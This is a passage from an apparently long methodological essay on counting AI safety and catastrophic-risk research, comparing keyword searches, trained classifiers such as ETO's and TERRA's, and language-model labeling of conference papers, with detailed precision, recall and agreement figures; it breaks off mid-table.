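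The critics' best answer is that labels have consequences regardless of intent. Silva argues that the companies' frontier safety frameworks determine which evaluations get built, and that these evaluations affect what researchers can get funded and published. If a funder uses a catastrophe label to divide its whole safety budget, the label works as a ranking. Counting papers can't show how often this happens. Calling the category "catastrophe-relevant" instead of "safety" would at least avoid suggesting that the excluded papers have nothing to do with keeping people safe.

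### Slow routes to catastrophe

Even with a better name, the category could miss catastrophes that build up gradually. AI might help a small group accumulate power over decades, while surveillance spreads and courts and elections weaken, until nobody can reverse the process. This is harder to picture as a catastrophe than an event such as a pandemic or an AI system escaping control. A codebook that lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could exclude most research on this gradual process, and so could ETO's "directly and proximately" test.

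Some experts take such routes seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of harm from 24 AI risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which appears to summarize the same work, includes the comment that power centralization may be the most persistent risk because it reinforces itself and is hard to reverse by technical means alone.

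Labeling is difficult because each paper usually covers only one small part of the process. A study of police using facial recognition in one city doesn't describe a catastrophe. A labeler who judges papers one at a time could exclude hundreds of such studies from the category, even if the trends they document would together be catastrophic.

Including every paper on a related harm would make the category too broad. The Silva dataset has 28 papers on catastrophic risk. Someone worried about permanent dictatorship might add its 187 papers on misinformation and 27 on surveillance and policing. That would raise the total to 242, almost nine times as many, and most of the added papers would probably contain nothing about lasting or irreversible harm.

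Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask, without answering, how researchers could place today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on a common continuum of power asymmetry and lost human agency. Such a continuum might clarify how the harms are connected, but labelers would still have to decide where on it catastrophic risk begins.

One workable rule would count papers that study how harms accumulate, including how separate harms reinforce one another or when they become irreversible, and give them their own tag. The codebook would also need to state a time horizon. The MIT page charts experts' estimates of catastrophic probability for 2025 to 2030, and a process that takes 30 years could look unlikely over those five years no matter how badly it ended. Even with a longer horizon, some critics would find the rule too narrow because it leaves out local studies of surveillance, which may be the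 best evidence that harms have begun to accumulate.

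## Can keyword searches and trained classifiers find the relevant papers?

A study has to apply whichever rule it adopts to thousands of papers. Keyword searches and trained classifiers both do this with little effort.

### Searching for the name of the risk

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used the simplest keyword list, which has two phrases. They searched OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. In July 2024 the search returned 3,437 documents, which covered pandemics and climate change as well as AI.

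"Global catastrophic risk" is a good search term because hardly anyone outside the field uses it. "Existential risk" works less well because it has other uses, such as describing a patient's illness. To remove irrelevant results, Jehn and colleagues grouped the documents by how many references they shared and discarded those with little or no connection to the rest. They then read titles and abstracts from each group and dropped eight groups that most of the team considered irrelevant. After closer reading, they dropped three more that contained very few relevant documents. Their review used 1,105 documents, about a third of what the search had found. They also checked the unconnected documents by hand and added back a few important ones.

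Such a short list of search phrases finds only papers that use the field's own terms. Jehn and colleagues wanted those papers, and they point out that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger. Researchers have studied nuclear war for decades, for example, yet it didn't form its own group in the results, perhaps because many of them never use either phrase to describe it.

AI research has the same problem. A paper that tests whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus, or one on detecting deception in a model, might never mention existential risk. A marketing paper that mentions existential risk once in its conclusion would match a search for that term if OpenAlex had the full text, but not if it had only the abstract.

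### Searching for the names of research topics

A list of technical terms can find papers that never name a catastrophe. For their study of robustness, interpretability and reward learning, Toner and Acharya took terms from three overviews of AI safety and the papers those overviews cited. Their list had 25 entries, including these:

| Area | Some of the search terms |
|---|---|
| Robustness | adversarial example, safe exploration, error correction, fail-safe |
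| Interpretability | interpretab\*, explainab\*, transparency |
| Reward learning | human feedback, inverse reinforcement learning, corrigibility, wireheading |
| General | AI alignment, superintelligence, artificial general intelligence |

The asterisk stands for any ending, so "interpretab\*" matches both "interpretable" and "interpretability". They left out "distributional shift", which means a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. One of their overviews treated it as a safety problem, but researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning.

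Toner and Acharya selected every citation cluster in which at least 5% of papers matched the search terms and at least half were about AI, rather than simply counting the matching papers. A paper that used none of the terms could therefore be included if enough other papers in its cluster used them.

This selected 42 clusters, many of them irrelevant. They read 20 to 30 titles from each and dropped 29 clusters, including ones on spelling correction, visual navigation and electronic health records. The term "error correction" may well explain why spelling correction was selected. They then sampled papers from the other 13 clusters and kept eight of those clusters.

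The method also left out a cluster that dealt directly with the risks of advanced AI. Its 1,268 papers and books included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into technical research problems. Toner and Acharya found the cluster while exploring and described it in an appendix. It didn't meet their criteria because it wasn't mainly technical research on one type of safety. They estimated that 41% of the cluster was relevant, so including all of it would have added about 750 irrelevant papers.

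Even the estimates from reading samples were unreliable. Toner and Acharya give the relevant share of one of the reward-learning clusters as 81% in their main text and 56% in their appendix, a 25-point difference, although their stated margin of error is 10 points.

### Broad terms and narrow terms

Anyone who writes a keyword list has to decide how specific each term should be. "Alignment" by itself would match papers on lining up medical images. "AI alignment" avoids those papers but would miss an abstract about "aligning language models with human preferences".

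*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used a much longer list and ran into both problems. Roytburg and Miller drew 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields, and asked two graduate researchers to review them. The safety terms include "distributional shift", which Toner and Acharya had rejected, as well as "testing", "validation" and "honesty". Some terms on the list have other meanings in other sciences, such as "phase transitions", which can refer to melting ice, and "model organism", which can refer to fruit flies. Others, such as "AI auditing for safety", are so specific that few abstracts are likely to contain them.

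The appendix lists nine safety terms under catastrophic and existential outcomes, such as "AI arms race" and "AI misuse". None of the safety terms printed there names biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so a search would find a paper on chatbots and pathogens only if it matched some other term, such as "red teaming".

Roytburg and Miller tested their lists on 225 papers, of which 75 were on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The safety list found 68 of the 75 safety papers, a recall of 91%, but its false-positive rate was 41%. The ethics list did worse, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 56%.

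The recall figures are probably too high, because the safety and ethics papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords and so were unusually likely to contain those keywords. A fairer test would use relevant papers found in another way, such as by asking researchers for examples.

The 41% can't apply to the whole corpus either. Only 11,831 of the 102,329 papers, or 12%, matched any term on either list, so the safety list can't have wrongly flagged 41% of the irrelevant ones. The rate may be so high because the test counted ethics papers, which share much of their vocabulary with safety papers, as false positives for the safety list. Putting the 41% into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a negative number of safety papers.

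### Adding a language model as a second filter

Because the lists matched so many irrelevant papers, Roytburg and Miller sent every match to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a language model from Google. In the prompt, they defined both fields and told the model to judge a paper's main topic instead of just looking for keywords. They also told it to reject papers that merely applied AI to another subject or were only loosely related to safety or ethics. For each paper, the model returned a yes or no, a category, a confidence score and a one-sentence reason.

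The model accepted 6,442 papers, a little over half of those that had matched a keyword. It accepted 98% of the matches from ICLR, 90% from ICML and 53% from NeurIPS. All three conferences publish general machine learning research, so it's unclear why the keywords would work so much better at one than another.

To check the filter, two annotators reviewed 120 of its decisions, 40 from each of three conferences. One agreed with the model on 109 (91%) and the other on 113 (94%). They agreed with each other on 111, and Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. But 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so that figure appears to be the raw agreement rate. If each annotator accepted about half the papers, the true kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

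The check suggests that the model removed false positives much as the annotators would have. But all 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check can't show how many relevant papers the keywords missed. The filter can't recover those papers because it is applied only to papers that matched a keyword.

Keywords also determined where each accepted paper fell on Roytburg and Miller's scale from ethics to safety:

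safety score = safety terms matched / (safety terms matched + ethics terms matched)

"Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers on explaining loan decisions could end up in different fields because they use different words.

### How a trained classifier learns

ETO built the best-documented classifier for AI safety research, in five steps:

1. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant or not. They had gathered articles that might be about safety, some from AI research in general and others from workshops and conferences related to safety.
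2. ETO added 15,000 unlabeled AI articles and divided the whole collection into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%).
3. Using the development set, ETO created 83 labeling functions. A labeling function is a simple rule that votes on whether an article is relevant, or abstains. One might vote "relevant" whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example". ETO kept only functions with a precision of at least 74% on the development set.
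4. Software combined the votes into a label for each article in the training set. These labels are called weak because they are educated guesses that nobody has checked one by one.
5. ETO fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes, to the weak labels. It then compared the model's answers with human labels in the validation set.

This method lets a team turn a few thousand human labels into a much larger training set. But the resulting classifier has a lot in common with a keyword search. Of the 83 functions, 69 looked for particular words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or publication year. The other 14 depended on which group of similarly worded articles the article belonged to. The classifier can still find relevant articles that contain none of the chosen keywords, because they may share other words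 with articles that do.

Using publication years could exaggerate the growth in safety research. If one of the functions treated recent articles as more likely to be relevant, the classifier might have learned to do the same. ETO's documentation doesn't list the individual functions, so readers can't tell from it whether this happened.

### What the validation scores mean

ETO measured a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on the validation set, which give an F1 score of 76.3%. Some of the classifier's errors are debatable, because when other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the original labels only 75% of the time.

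Of the validation articles that ETO's classifier flagged, 73% were relevant, but the share may differ in the wider literature. ETO also reports a macro F1 of 82.5%. Together, these figures imply that about 30% of the labeled validation articles were relevant, and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. At that error rate, it would flag at least 13% of all AI research, but it flagged only about 2%. The irrelevant articles in the validation set were presumably harder to classify than usual, since ETO had looked for articles that might be about safety.

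The classifier's precision on AI research as a whole could therefore be higher or lower than 73%. Irrelevant articles would be easier to rule out, which would raise precision, but there would be far more of them for each relevant article, which would lower it. ETO could measure this precision by having people label a random sample of the articles the classifier flagged.

ETO runs its safety classifier only on articles that its AI classifier has already accepted, and the AI classifier needs an English title or abstract. The AI classifier might reject a paper on an international agreement to limit advanced AI because the paper reads like political science. If the AI classifier accepted 87% of the safety articles and the safety classifier found 80% of those, together they would find only about 70% of the safety articles.

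### CSET's comparison of four methods

The 87% in that example is the AI classifier's recall in Schoeberl and colleagues' comparison of four methods for finding AI research of every kind. The first method was a keyword search with 104 English terms, and the second was a classifier trained on arXiv's subject tags. The third, fields of study, compared each paper's text with descriptions of academic fields drawn from Wikipedia and the sources it cites. The fourth accepted whole clusters of papers if most of their papers seemed to be about AI.

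They used arXiv's tags as one reference standard. They also checked how many papers from 13 leading AI conferences each method found:

| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Recall on conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| Trained classifier | 89% | 87% | 81% |

The classifier was clearly the best of the four methods. The keyword search missed half the conference papers, even though CSET had developed the terms carefully. Of 72 million publications, at least one method selected about five million, but all four agreed on only 595,000.

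This result is limited evidence for choosing a method for catastrophic risk. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from arXiv's tags and was scored against the same kind of tags on other papers. Its training data also included many of the conference papers. More than a million arXiv papers already had tags, but nobody has tagged papers for catastrophic risk on that scale, so a team would have to create its own labels.

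The rarity of relevant papers would also lower precision. About 16% of the papers in the classifier's test set were AI research, and judging from its scores, it wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest. If only 1% of papers had been relevant and the classifier had made errors at the same rates, its precision would have fallen from 89% to about 30%.

People also disagree much more about catastrophic risk than about what counts as AI, and even the AI label had doubtful cases. Schoeberl and colleagues wanted each method to find every paper from the 13 conferences. One paper the classifier missed was a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, which many readers would say isn't an AI paper. Disputes like this could affect a large share of the papers relevant to catastrophic risk.

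### The Existential Risk Research Assessment

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography run by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, has trained a classifier on judgments about whether papers are relevant to catastrophic risk. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp et al., 2020) describes how the project combined a keyword search, volunteers and a neural network.

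They began by running the search terms used to build an existing bibliography in Scopus, an index of mainly journal articles. When the search missed a paper that was in both the bibliography and Scopus, they added a term that would find it, unless every suitable term was too general. The final list included "human extinction", "doomsday" and "survival of humanity". They also searched papers' reference lists for eight of the terms, which can find a paper that never mentions existential risk but cites a paper with "existential risk" in its title.

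Volunteers then judged the results against written criteria. CSER counts a risk as catastrophic if it would kill at least about 10 million people, and as existential if it would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization. To qualify, a paper must be explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of such a risk. A study of the geological traces of an old asteroid impact doesn't qualify, and by the same standard, neither would a paper on making language models more robust unless it explicitly addressed a global catastrophe. TERRA would therefore miss much of the technical research that a broader subject rule or an expected-effect rule might include.

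Anyone could volunteer to assess publications, and by the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 of them. At least one person marked 2,313 as relevant. The volunteers agreed much more about what to exclude than about what to include. Among the 5,961 publications with two or more assessors, average agreement was 87%, but it fell to 56% for the 1,722 that at least one person considered relevant. Agreement on publications about AI was significantly higher than 56%.

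Shackelford and colleagues trained the neural network on the first 200 words of each abstract. They used 80% of the assessed publications that had abstracts for training and the rest for testing. The network gave each publication a probability of being relevant, and a cut-off determined which ones it flagged. A low cut-off finds more of the relevant publications but also lets in more irrelevant ones. They published three settings and applied them to 2,758 publications that nobody had assessed:

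| Setting | Recall | Precision | Publications flagged | Estimated relevant among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall setting, about one in four flagged publications would be relevant, and a reader could skip more than half of the unassessed publications. That would help someone compiling a bibliography, but counting the flagged publications would overstate the amount of relevant research about fourfold.

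Correcting the counts is less reliable than it looks. All three settings were applied to the same 2,758 publications, so dividing the estimated number of relevant publications by the recall should give the same total for each, but it gives roughly 320, 310 and 245. So at least some of the test's precision and recall figures must be wrong for the new publications. CSER's *Machine Learning*, a page on the project's website, gives similar scores for another version of the model and warns that it probably won't do as well on publications nobody has assessed.

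The 96% recall also covers only publications that the search had found, so it leaves out relevant work that didn't use the search terms or wasn't in Scopus, which Shackelford and colleagues say omits many books. Each month, volunteers were emailed recent publications to assess that the model had classified as relevant. If the model missed some kind of relevant paper, volunteers would assess fewer papers of that kind, which would make the mistake harder to correct in later versions.

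It is unclear whether TERRA is still being updated. CSER's home page for the project, *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, still describes monthly updates "from June 2019 to today", but the newest entry in CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* is from January 2021. The automated search seems to have continued after that, because CSER's *All publications* includes papers from 2024. One of them, about a regional city's recovery from the pandemic, sounds unlikely to meet TERRA's criteria.

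### Rare examples, inherited rules and old vocabulary

TERRA covered every kind of catastrophe. A team that wanted a similar classifier for AI alone would have trouble finding enough examples of relevant papers. Silva's corpus has 28 papers on topics whose names suggest catastrophic risk. A random sample of 2,806 papers from the corpus, as many as ETO's staff labeled, would contain about one of them. Even if all of Silva's safety papers counted as relevant, the sample would contain only about 90.

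The team would therefore have to gather likely papers before labeling them, probably by searching for keywords or looking in places known for safety research. This makes labeling practical, but the classifier may then miss the same kinds of papers that the search missed. For example, if nobody gathers papers on how AI could gradually weaken democracies, the classifier is unlikely to learn that such papers are relevant.

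A classifier also learns its annotators' rule, including any consistent mistakes they make in applying it. For example, the better ETO's classifier imitates its annotators, the more research agendas it will reject. This problem can't show up in the validation scores, because the validation labels follow the same rule. Occasional mistakes do less harm, because they partly cancel out.

The words researchers use also change. Roytburg and Miller's 2025 list includes "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "sandbagging" (when a model deliberately does badly on a test). None of these terms was in the list Toner and Acharya published in 2022. CSET's keywords for AI research, which date from 2019 and 2020, include "restricted Boltzmann machine" but not "large language model".

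An old term can also become less useful as more people adopt it. Shackelford and colleagues found that the share of publications in TERRA's search results that volunteers considered relevant fell over the decades up to 2017.

Trained classifiers also become outdated, because they have no examples of phrases that came into use after the annotators finished. Retraining fixes this but requires new labels. arXiv continually supplies these for AI research in general, but somebody has to pay people to label more safety papers. Schoeberl and colleagues had 130% more AI-tagged papers available than in 2019, and their new classifier's precision was 89%, up from 83%. ETO has added topics and updated its data several times since introducing its safety label in 2023, but its change log lists no retraining of the safety classifier. For two newer topics, large language models and chip design, ETO uses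 a language model with written instructions, an approach that needed far fewer labeled examples.

A broad keyword search works best for gathering candidate papers on catastrophic AI risk, and a classifier works best for ranking them or applying the same rule every month. Neither gives a trustworthy count of relevant papers on its own. Researchers who want one should label a random sample of the papers the method selected and a much larger random sample of the papers it rejected.

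## Can language models label relevance from a title and abstract?

Researchers who lack the labeled examples to train a classifier can instead give a large language model a written definition. The model needs few or no examples, and it can usually tell from context which sense of a word an abstract uses. In 2026, two studies used this method to sort tens of thousands of conference papers by whether they were about AI safety. Neither published labels for relevance to catastrophic risk, so both are evidence about a related and probably easier task.

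### Two studies of conference papers

The LessWrong dataset covers the 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 by three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), except NeurIPS 2026, which hadn't taken place yet. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; or truthfulness, reliability and explainability. Each of the 2,328 safety papers then got one of 17 subfields and a score on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety.

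The team adjusted the prompt until the classification seemed fair by their own criteria. They published the rubric and the model's reasoning, so readers can look up why any paper got its label. But they reported no comparison with labels from experts or a second model.

The team said it didn't score relevance to existential risk because language models judged it poorly. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but the team gave no error rates or examples and didn't name the models. It also found that human judgments contradicted each other in some cases, so it's unclear what standard the models failed to meet.

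Silva sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences in two passes. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose among four similar classes. Silva prompted it to pick safety or ethics whenever it was unsure, because the second pass could remove papers kept by mistake but couldn't recover dropped ones. The model kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

In the second pass, another version of the model read these papers with a prompt of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of borderline cases. It scored how central the safety or ethics concern was: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal as important as the paper's others, and 3 for the main goal. The study dropped papers that scored 1, which removed 990 of the safety papers, or 31%, and left 2,182. Using the long prompt only on the candidates cost about 81% less than using it on every paper would have.

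The second pass could record an objection, such as that a safety paper belonged under ethics, but it couldn't change the paper's class. A paper on detecting deception that the first pass had mislabeled as ordinary reliability research never reached the second pass.

The two studies have a lot in common, so similar results from them are weaker evidence than similar results from studies with different models and definitions. Both used DeepSeek models, their four classes are nearly the same, and all 17 of the LessWrong subfields are among Silva's 19. They also cover many of the same papers. For the three conferences that appear in both, the yearly totals for 2020, 2022 and 2023 match exactly, and the two corpora probably share about 41,000 papers. An easy test would be to compare the two labels on every shared paper, but nobody seems to have published this comparison.

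### Where two models agree and where they don't

To check the labels, Silva reran both passes on samples with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, using the same prompts. The first-pass sample had 400 papers, 100 from each class. With the results weighted to match the whole corpus, the two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper 98% of the time. Each model kept about 12% of papers, and two labelers choosing at random at that rate would agree about 78% of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for this chance agreement, was 0.89, meaning the models achieved about nine-tenths of the possible improvement over chance.

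They did much worse on the gate, with a kappa of 0.46 despite 85% agreement. The high share of candidates that passed, 77%, explains only part of the low kappa. If the second model had also passed 77% of candidates, chance agreement would have been 65% and kappa would have been 0.58. A kappa of 0.46 implies that the second model passed about 90%.

This table for 100 candidates is a reconstruction that fits the published figures. It gives a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.79.

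| | Second model passes | Second model drops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study's model passes | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Study's model drops | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

AC1 is high because the models agree on nearly all the papers that the study's model passed. Kappa is low because they often disagree about which papers to remove. Of the 24 papers that at least one model removed, they agreed on only nine. This disagreement matters because the gate's purpose is to remove papers.

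In almost all of the disagreements, the second model passed a paper that the first had rejected. If the second model had applied the gate to all 8,374 candidates, about 7,500 would have passed instead of 6,408. Silva doesn't report agreement on the gate separately for safety and ethics, so it's unclear how many of the extra thousand or so would have been safety papers.

The gate is the judgment in either study closest to catastrophic relevance, since both are matters of degree. But the gate is easier, because a model can often determine from an abstract whether safety is the main goal or an afterthought, but usually not whether a method would still work on a much more capable system. Agreement on catastrophic relevance would therefore probably be lower than on the gate, at least under an expected-effect rule.

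### What the human review can't show

One of the study's authors then reviewed every disagreement in the two samples on a label that mattered to the findings. The author agreed with the study's model on 96 of the 131 disputed labels (73%), which came from 124 papers.

More than half of the disputes were about other things, such as whether an abstract mentioned harm to people or named Black communities, which Silva needed for the study's argument about whose harms count. Only 64 concerned whether a paper belonged in the study:

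| Disputed label | Disputes | Author sided with the study's model |
|---|---|---|
| First pass: keep or drop | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Gate: central enough or not | 34 | 29 (85%) |
| Harm to people, and race | 67 | 55 (82%) |

The author sided with the study's model on 41 of the 64, or 64%. All 18 of its first-pass errors were papers it should have dropped, including ones on statistical bias and on the security of narrow models. Such errors are expected from a prompt that favors keeping papers, and the gate may have removed some of these papers later. On the gate, the author mostly agreed with the stricter model.

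These percentages don't cover papers on which the models agreed. If both gave a paper the same wrong label, the author never saw the paper. This could easily happen because both models had the same prompt and abstract, so a badly worded rule could lead both to the same mistake. The models agreed on whether to keep or drop about 67,900 papers in the corpus. If both were wrong about 1% of those, about 680 papers would be mislabeled, almost a third as many as the 2,182 in the safety class.

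Missed papers are especially hard to rule out. The first pass rejected 60,916 papers, and the sample included 200 of them. Suppose an expert had read all 200 and agreed with every rejection. If we treat the 200 as a simple random sample, up to 1.5% of all the rejections, or about 900 papers, could still be wrong.

The author had a background in AI engineering and some knowledge of safety and ethics, and worked from the same abstracts and definitions as the models. This is a reasonable way to check whether the models followed Silva's definitions, but it doesn't show whether a specialist in biosecurity or AI control would consider a paper relevant to catastrophe.

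Another check compared the models' subfield labels, but only by broad group. The models agreed 85% of the time (kappa 0.83). One group combines biological risk and scheming with safeguards and tests for toxic output, so the models could agree on the group and still disagree about whether a paper was on biological risk. The sample also included only 100 randomly chosen safety candidates. Silva treats 28 papers as research on catastrophic risk, and about one of them would be expected among those 100, so the check barely tests the count of 28.

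### How the prompt's definition moves the labels

A model that follows its instructions perfectly can still produce labels that another researcher would reject. Silva compared the study's first-pass labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, matching papers by title, conference and year. This found 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that the earlier study had labeled from conferences in both corpora.

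The first pass was supposed to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, but it gave the safety label to only 27% of the 1,882 matched papers that the earlier study had labeled safety. If the gate had then removed papers from that 27% at the same rate as other safety candidates, about 350 would have been left, or 19% of the 1,882.

The two prompts define safety differently. Roytburg and Miller told their model that safety means making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. Their prompt gave an example that counts as safety, a method for making language models produce less harmful content, and one that doesn't, protection from traditional cybersecurity threats. They also assigned AI governance to ethics, whereas Silva made it a subfield of safety. A paper on an international agreement to limit dangerous AI could therefore be labeled ethics in one study and safety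 in the other, even if neither model made a mistake.

Agreement also depended on where the papers appeared. It was 96.6% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, and 95.3% at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, but only 37.3% at NeurIPS. Papers at ethics conferences are presumably easier to label because most qualify under almost any definition. At a general machine learning conference, a model has to separate safety papers from many more ordinary technical papers that use similar words. Labeling papers as relevant to catastrophic risk would often require the same kind of judgment.

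Of 344 matched papers that the earlier study had put in a separate explainability category, the new study labeled 19% as safety and 45% as reliability. As with adversarial robustness, neither study's labels are wrong under its own definitions. A count of catastrophe-relevant papers would depend even more on the definition used, because researchers disagree more about what makes a paper relevant to catastrophe.

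### From safety papers to catastrophe-relevant papers

A reader who wants papers on catastrophic risk from either dataset has to choose subfields. The narrowest plausible choice is control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk. In the LessWrong dataset, these subfields have 9, 34, 55 and 3 papers respectively, or 101 of the 2,328 safety papers (4.3%). In Silva's dataset, 28 of 2,182 papers (1.3%) are on the same topics.

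The two datasets cover different years, which probably explains part of the gap. The LessWrong dataset has 999 safety papers from 2026, and Silva stopped at 2025. For 2020 to 2025, Silva's ten conferences include all three in the LessWrong dataset, so if both models had labeled the shared papers alike, at most 28 of the 101 could come from those years. The LessWrong dataset has only nine safety papers from 2019, so at least 64 of the 101 would have to be from 2026, which is possible because research on these topics has grown quickly.

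But the studies may also have labeled similar papers differently. Silva had two extra subfields, one for auditing and one for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, which together contain 104 papers. Without those subfields, the model might have put some of these papers under dangerous-capability evaluations. The model could also name a second subfield for each paper, but the published counts use only the first. A paper on tricking a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen might therefore be counted under red-teaming and not among the 28.

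Whatever the explanation, the choice of subfields matters far more. This table starts with the 101 papers in the LessWrong dataset and adds the other subfields one at a time:

| Subfields counted | Papers added | Total | Share of safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four narrow topics | 101 | 101 | 4.3% | 0.18% |
| + model organisms (models built to misbehave for study) | 5 | 106 | 4.6% | 0.19% |
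| + monitoring | 53 | 159 | 6.8% | 0.28% |
| + scalable oversight | 164 | 323 | 13.9% | 0.58% |
| + safeguards | 199 | 522 | 22.4% | 0.94% |
| + red-teaming | 286 | 808 | 34.7% | 1.4% |
| + adversarial robustness | 298 | 1,106 | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| + alignment training | 457 | 1,563 | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| + interpretability | 657 | 2,220 | 95.4% | 4.0% |
| + multi-agent safety, agent foundations, policy, strategy and AI welfare | 108 | 2,328 | 100% | 4.2% |

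There is no obvious place to stop adding topics. Someone who includes monitoring because it could catch an AI system misbehaving will find it hard to exclude scalable oversight, which has a similar aim and three times as many papers. The order in which to add topics is also debatable. Someone worried mainly about loss of control might add agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems behave, before safeguards or red-teaming, while someone worried mainly about terrorism would add safeguards or red-teaming first.

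Adding the same subfields to Silva's 28 papers at first gives lower shares of safety papers than in the LessWrong dataset. The total is 13% instead of 22% after adding safeguards, and 57% instead of 67% after adding alignment training.

Silva and the LessWrong dataset differ more on individual subfields than on groups of subfields. Silva has 422 papers on red-teaming and 127 on adversarial robustness, while the LessWrong dataset has 286 and 298, but the two subfields together make up 25% of safety papers in each. Both subfields concern attacks on models, so the labeling models may have split papers between the two differently. If so, the count for a broad group is more reliable than the count for a small topic such as biological risk.

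### Tests against human reviewers

Better evidence on how language models compare with people comes from other fields, where researchers regularly screen titles and abstracts for literature reviews. A model can do well when the criteria are simple, such as whether a study tested a certain drug. Judging relevance to catastrophic risk requires interpretation, so the most useful tests are those with criteria that also have to be interpreted.

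*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) describes one such test, in which relevant papers had to treat eye gaze as socially meaningful. Using an eye tracker wasn't enough for a study to qualify. A study of social inference could qualify even if it wasn't described as research on the meaning of gaze.

The leader of one review screened all 1,131 titles and abstracts. Four trained students divided the same set among themselves, and ChatGPT and Gemini models screened it seven times. The leader then read 859 papers in full and found that 316 qualified.

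| Labeler | Papers kept | Qualifying papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Review leader, student team, and GPT-5.4 twice in files of about 100 | 42–45% | 82–83% |
| GPT-5.4, groups of 10 | 45% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4, all papers at once | 35% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of about 100 | 57% | 84% |
| Gemini 3, files of about 100 | 63% | 77% |
| Gemini 3, all papers at once | 59% | 66% |

At its best, GPT-5.4 labeled papers about as well as trained people. It agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, which was only 73% of the time. But both people and models missed at least 16% of the qualifying papers. Since both had trouble, part of the problem may be that titles and abstracts leave out information that labelers need.

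The true recall was probably lower, because the leader read a paper in full only if at least one of four labelers had kept it: the leader, the students, or the first runs of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 in files of about 100. Nobody knows how many qualifying papers all four missed. Silva's review of disputes couldn't catch papers that every labeler missed either, although Figalová and colleagues did check papers that the labelers had agreed to keep. Reading only the kept papers also puts the other runs at a disadvantage, because a qualifying paper that only they found wouldn't count in their favor.

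A test closer to AI safety used the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks described in published frameworks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to sort these risks into seven classes. Its answers matched the repository's hand-coded labels 83% of the time, with a macro F1 of 81%.

Many of the mismatches involved overlapping classes. One entry described the risk that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. GPT-4o classified it as misinformation, while the repository listed it under discrimination and toxicity. Rao and colleagues argue that such answers aren't necessarily wrong. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably make fewer real mistakes, but it would still have to choose one class for a risk that belongs in three.

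This suggests that language models can follow a subject rule fairly well when the subject is stated. The GPT-4o test is weaker evidence about relevance because every entry already described an AI risk, so the model never had to find a few relevant items among thousands of irrelevant ones.

Labeling relevance from a title and abstract is much harder, as Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*. They argued that a prompt alone may not give a model enough context, so they trained a small model further on people's decisions for one literature review. On 8,277 studies, the model agreed with the human coder 86.4% of the time. It found 91.2% of the relevant studies and correctly rejected 86.4% of the others.

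Those numbers imply that only about 34 of the 8,277 studies were relevant. The model would have found 31 of them and wrongly flagged about 1,120 others, a precision of under 3%. A reviewer could still use it to skip more than 7,000 studies while missing three relevant ones, but counting the flagged studies would overestimate the number of relevant ones by a factor of about 34.

### Sensitivity to the prompt, the model and chance

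A labeler's results can also depend on choices that readers rarely notice, such as which language model it uses. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested eight models on two psychiatry reviews. In the smaller one, GPT-5-mini found all 63 papers that people had included in the end, while Claude Sonnet found 33.

The larger review had 7,741 abstracts, of which people had included 71. When the models did badly, Godhwani and Benrimoh reorganized the criteria under headings and reworded them to favor inclusion. They tried the new prompt on some of the cheaper models:

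| Model and prompt | Included papers found, of 71 | Other papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
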